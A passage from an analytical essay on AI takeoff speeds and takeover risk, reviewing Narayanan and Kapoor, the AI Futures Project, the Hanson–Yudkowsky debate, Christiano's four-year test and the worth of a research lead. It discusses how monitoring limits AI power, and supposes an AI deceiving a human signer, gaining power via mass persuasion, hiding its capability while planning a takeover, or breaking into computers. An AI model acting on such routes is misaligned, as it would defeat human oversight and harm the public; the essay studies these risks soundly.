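Narayanan and Kapoor object to the emphasis on intelligence. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they argue that power is what matters, and define it as "the ability to modify one's environment". A highly intelligent AI could still have no access to a bank account. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the system, and should be. They think people can keep control by auditing and monitoring AI systems and giving each one only the access it needs. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

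Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, similarly argues that people's power doesn't depend mainly on their intelligence. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists don't run the world, and presidents are powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept their government as legitimate. Presidents would have much less power if they had to rely on their own cleverness. Patel adds that developers are making AI more intelligent by training it for valuable tasks such as programming, which have little to do with gaining power.

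Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal ways, so he does not conclude that AI will be harmless. He thinks this is more likely than one AI outwitting the world, and gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. The example is not reassuring if groups turn intelligence into power much better than individuals do, because an AI with thousands of copies would be more like a group. A reader replied to Patel that human groups have to combine different people's talents through politics, whereas each copy of an AI could have both a physicist's knowledge and a politician's social skill.

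The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious organisations such as hospitals. It expects the most eager users to set the pace, and considers AI companies, governments and armed forces especially important. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. But using AI is different from giving it authority. An official who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore the answer, at least while somebody in the office has the time and knowledge to judge it.

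The two sides also disagree about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit. It argues that the most talented person in a city of a million is usually better than the most talented in a village of 100, and the best in the world is better still, so the best performance seen so far is probably not the best possible.

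But an AI might not need superhuman persuasion. It could hold millions of conversations at once, and many of its requests could seem to be in the other person's interest. For example, a manager saves money by letting an AI run the payroll unsupervised. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, AI could gain a lot of power from people acting sensibly by their own standards.

An AI's capability is different from its power, but outside limits on its power work only while people enforce them. Suppose a bank requires a human signature on every large payment. The rule limits what an AI can do with the bank's money, however intelligent the AI is, unless it can deceive the person signing. If the bank drops the rule to keep up with a faster competitor, the AI gains power without becoming more capable.

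The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring is useful while AI is near the human level, but doubts that it would contain a superintelligence. The group compares the problem to computer security, where good passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also try to make sure that their own staff are loyal, and the group thinks AI developers must likewise make sure that an AI does not want to harm people.

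### Hanson and Yudkowsky

An AI would find it much easier to seize power if no other AI were nearly as capable. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was largely about whether one AI could get that far ahead. Hanson expected many organisations to improve AI together, while Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of everyone else.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) summarises Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. Hanson compared AI to farming and industry, which many people developed over decades or centuries, with each invention making others possible. Yudkowsky thought the change might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting.

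Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate, well-made parts. A system far better at innovation than the rest of the world would need better versions of thousands of these parts, and he argued that a small project could not produce them all. He compared Bostrom's picture to somebody in the year 1000 hearing about "industry" and imagining that a blacksmith would forge one.

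Hanson also thought isolation would hurt the project. It could earn money for further research by selling its improvements, but its rivals could then learn from what it sold. Keeping the improvements secret would mean losing that income. Either way, he could not see how the project would outpace everyone else.

Events since then have supported each side on different points. Hanson thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference. Today a single training process gives a model thousands of skills, and the Transformer design seems to have made a very large difference. This makes it easier to imagine one project improving at everything together. But Hanson has been right so far about the business of AI. The leading developers sell access to their models, depend on revenue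 and investors to buy chips, and soon face competitors with similar products.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a sudden lead is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to science and nuclear weapons. One more round of growth in AI might likewise produce a system that could dominate the rest.

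The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it may have missed large gains that were available. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, he argued, and should find such gains earlier. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for science either. Brains that evolved for jobs such as chipping stone axes turned out to be general enough to design nuclear plants, he said, and AI might also become general suddenly. Alexander concluded that the comparison with chimpanzees should not count for much. Christiano's reply does weaken the comparison, but it gives no reason why the gains that companies find must be small.

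### Christiano's four-year test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that this slightly worse AI would already transform the world. He proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

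World output now doubles about every 25 years, or less than 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years, as in Christiano's slow takeoff, requires 19% a year. His slow takeoff would therefore be very fast by ordinary standards, and much of it could happen within the few years that Bostrom's "moderate" takeoff would last. In 2022, Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance that takeoff would be even faster.

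The test matters because the balance of power would depend on how advanced rivals' technology already was. If nearly-as-good AI had first spread through the economy for several years, governments and competitors would have it too, along with military technology almost as advanced as the leader's. An AI seeking control would then have to defeat a world much harder to surprise than today's.

AI Impacts compared the test with economic history, where the likely exceptions are thousands of years old, such as the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. This only weakly supports Christiano, because estimates of prehistoric output are mostly guesswork and no earlier technology could do its own research.

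Yudkowsky gave several reasons why the warning might never come. Regulators could keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market until after a more dangerous system existed. An AI planning a takeover could pretend to be less capable than it was. Steady progress can also have sudden effects. In Alexander's illustration, an AI's IQ triples every year, and the rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in an obscure journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society.

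The economy could also fail the test even if AI grew at a constant rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows fivefold each year while the rest grows by 3%, total output rises by about 75% over the first four years and by about 145% in the fifth. The economy therefore more than doubles in one year without first doubling over four. If the AI part only tripled each year, the economy would pass the test. Fivefold growth could not continue for long in industries that need new factories, so the example is most realistic for software and other services.

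Economic output is also an imperfect guide to power. An AI that took control by breaking into computers or winning the trust of officials would not have to double the world's output first. In late 2026 the effect of AI on productivity was still hard to detect, yet research at Anthropic seemed to have sped up considerably. That order fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than Christiano's. However, rivals can use AI to gain some protection without much effect on GDP, for example by finding and repairing flaws in their own software.

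### What a three-month lead is worth

The public race was very close in November 2026, when OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) within about a week. The best open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run, trailed by months. A lead of the same length would matter much more if AI research accelerated. The table uses Epoch AI's usual pace of about 14 ECI points a year.

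| Lead over a rival | Value at the usual pace | Value at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One week | One week's progress, or 0.3 points | Ten weeks' progress, or 2.7 points |
| Three months | Three months' progress, or 3.5 points | Two and a half years' progress, or 35 points |
| Six months | Six months' progress, or 7 points | Five years' progress, or 70 points |

At the usual pace of progress, a three-month lead is smaller than the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2. At ten times that pace, it is larger than the 24-point improvement from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, and almost as large as the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Fable 5.2. A one-week lead would still be fairly modest at the faster pace.

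The gap between the leader and its rival would take time to grow. Suppose the leader automates its research and speeds up tenfold, and its rival does the same three months later. At first the rival is three months behind, measured in progress at the original pace. After one month it is 12 months behind, and after three months it is 30 months behind. Then the rival speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. If the leader's AI reached its limits at that point, the rival would catch up three months later. This example assumes a tenfold acceleration, which may never happen, and that the rival can't steal or copy the leader's work.

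Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Whether making 30 months of progress during a three-month lead would be decisive depends on what the leader could do before the rival caught up. Three months is too short to build most factories, so the leader would have to work mainly with existing chips, money, machines and people. It might have an enormous advantage in breaking into computers, but its advantage would be much smaller in a long war that depended on producing ships and ammunition.

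Rivals might also act before the gap opened. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A government that expected to be hopelessly behind within three months would have a reason to sabotage the leader's data centres immediately, or to seek an agreement to slow down. Chan and colleagues also fear that a decisive lead could severely weaken checks and balances between states and within companies and governments. The people who controlled the AI could then be as dangerous as the AI itself.

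Nobody outside the companies knows how large the leads are, because public scores show when a company released a model, not when it first had one that good. If one company releases its models a month after finishing them and another waits six months, a tie in public means the company that waits longer is five months ahead. That lead is about six ECI points at the usual pace of progress, but if progress were ten times faster, it would equal more than four years of progress at the usual pace.

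Companies delay releases for many reasons, including safety tests and shortages of chips to serve customers. If they also kept their best models for research during an intelligence explosion, comparisons of public models would become less reliable just as the true gap became more important. These comparisons also understate how far open-weight models trail the best private ones. If the best open-weight model were six months behind the best public model, and the leading company had a private model six months ahead of that public model, the real gap would be a year.
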